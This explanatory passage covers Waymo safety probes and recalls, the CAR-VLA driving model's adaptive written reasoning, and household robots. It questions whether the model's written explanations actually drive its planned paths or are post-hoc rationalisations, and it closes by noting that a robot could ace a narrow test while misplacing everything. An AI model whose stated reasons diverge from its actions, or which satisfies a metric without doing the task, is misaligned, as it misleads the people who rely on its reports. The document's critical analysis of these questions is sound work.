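Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Most of the school bus violations NHTSA had identified came after the software update. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the update was adequate and has not yet reached a finding.

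#### An officer out of sight

After a collision, Waymo issued a recall over hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and that the last signal still applied. Waymo completed an update on November 6.

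NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Attributing the crash to one kind of novelty is of little use until they establish the cause.

In most of these failures, the cars could steer and brake well enough. Their errors were in interpreting what a row of cones, a stop arm or a raised hand required, or in deciding which of two rules took priority. Similarly, cars trained by self-play in simulation learned to avoid one another but not to stop at an empty junction. However, Waymo's cars have had less opportunity to fail at physical control, because the company keeps them out of snow and limits their driving in bad weather.

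### Does it help to put reasons into words?

People can say what a school bus's stop arm means, even though they can't say how they steer through a lane change. It is therefore appealing to have a driving system reason in words about situations like the stop arm. Some vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a route instruction, write out their reasoning before they produce a path for the car.

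Writing out reasoning takes time, and a car on an empty road has little to reason about. In *CAR-VLA*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to adjust how much it writes. The model first labels the scene as simple or complex and as low or high risk, and the label determines which of three modes it uses. The table below measures reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The last column shows how far a car travelling at 15 metres per second would go while the model produced its path.

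| Mode | Type of scene | Reasoning | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Intuition | Simple, low risk | None | 1.5 s | 22 m |
| Reflex Response | Any high risk | 127 tokens | 2.0 s | 30 m |
| Slow Thinking | Complex, low risk | 505 tokens | 3.5 s | 52 m |

In Reflex Response, the model generates text describing the main hazard, how urgent it is, what the car could do, what limits it and what it should do now. This is much quicker than Slow Thinking, but it still takes longer than generating no text, so the model responds more slowly to a pedestrian stepping out than to an empty road. The hypothetical driver in the UN regulation reacts in 0.75 seconds. Faster computers would shorten the extra delay, and a separate emergency brake could act while the model was still generating text.

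#### How much the reasoning improves the driving

The researchers tested CAR-VLA on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in recorded scenes on a combination of safety, progress and comfort. On the first version of NAVSIM, CAR-VLA scored 91.1 out of 100, the same as SGDrive, a model that writes no reasoning. On the second version, which measures more aspects of driving, CAR-VLA scored 90.3, and the best model without written reasoning scored 87.1.

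These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the 3-point lead may have other causes. A fairer test would be to train CAR-VLA with and without its written reasoning, but Chen and colleagues don't report one. They do report that adding a reward for good reasoning raised the score from 89.7 to 90.3. Part of that reward was for labelling the scene correctly, so this gain may not come from the explanations either.

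On a set of harder scenes, CAR-VLA scored 35.0, which is low but well ahead of the next best system's 27.1. In the second stage of the test, CAR-VLA did better than that system at making progress but worse at avoiding collisions, where it scored 79.0 to the other system's 87.3.

#### Do the words govern the action?

CAR-VLA generates its reasoning before its path, so the reasoning can influence the path, but the order doesn't show that it does. A model could output "stop for the pedestrian" but slow the car because of something else in the image.

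The way the model learned to explain itself is a reason for doubt. A larger AI model wrote the example explanations using hints based on how the human driver's speed changed next, so it was composing reasons for an action that had already happened. CAR-VLA then received separate rewards for writing text that resembled these examples and for planning good paths. Neither reward depended on whether the path followed from the text.

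An engineer could test whether the model's written explanation affects its driving by editing the text, for example from "a pedestrian is crossing" to "the road is clear", while leaving the images unchanged. If no such edit changed the planned path, the explanation would have had no effect. Chen and colleagues offer examples instead of this test. In one, a pedestrian is crossing, and CAR-VLA identifies the danger and plans to slow sharply. Its path is on average 1.3 metres from the human driver's, compared with 9.5 metres for AutoVLA, which treats the scene as straightforward. This is consistent with the explanation having helped, but a model that had simply learned to brake for pedestrians would produce the same path.

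Words and actions can come apart in people too, as they did for Reed and colleagues' ball players and for the Stanford drivers.

In the Austin school bus case, the car stopped correctly, then drove on, almost certainly because a person had answered "No". A good explanation can help a system that acts on words, but the system will also act on a wrong one.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot that tidies homes would face all these kinds of novelty in almost every house. A full saucepan is heavier than an empty one, and a child may have put a toy in the dishwasher. The robot may also find a perfume bottle on the floor, which the hotel cleaner in Autor's example knows is probably not rubbish.

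Some physical changes may matter little because the robot's control loops compensate for them. The robot arm that kept working in dimmed light is an example, but that test was small and took place in familiar surroundings, so it is weak evidence of how the arm would perform in a stranger's kitchen.

If driving is any guide, household customs will be harder for robots to handle. Waymo can map a city's streets and look up its traffic laws before it opens there, but nobody has written down where each family keeps its mugs or which pile of papers must stay on the table. A robot that put everything away safely in the wrong cupboards would get a perfect score on a test that counted only broken dishes and finished tasks.
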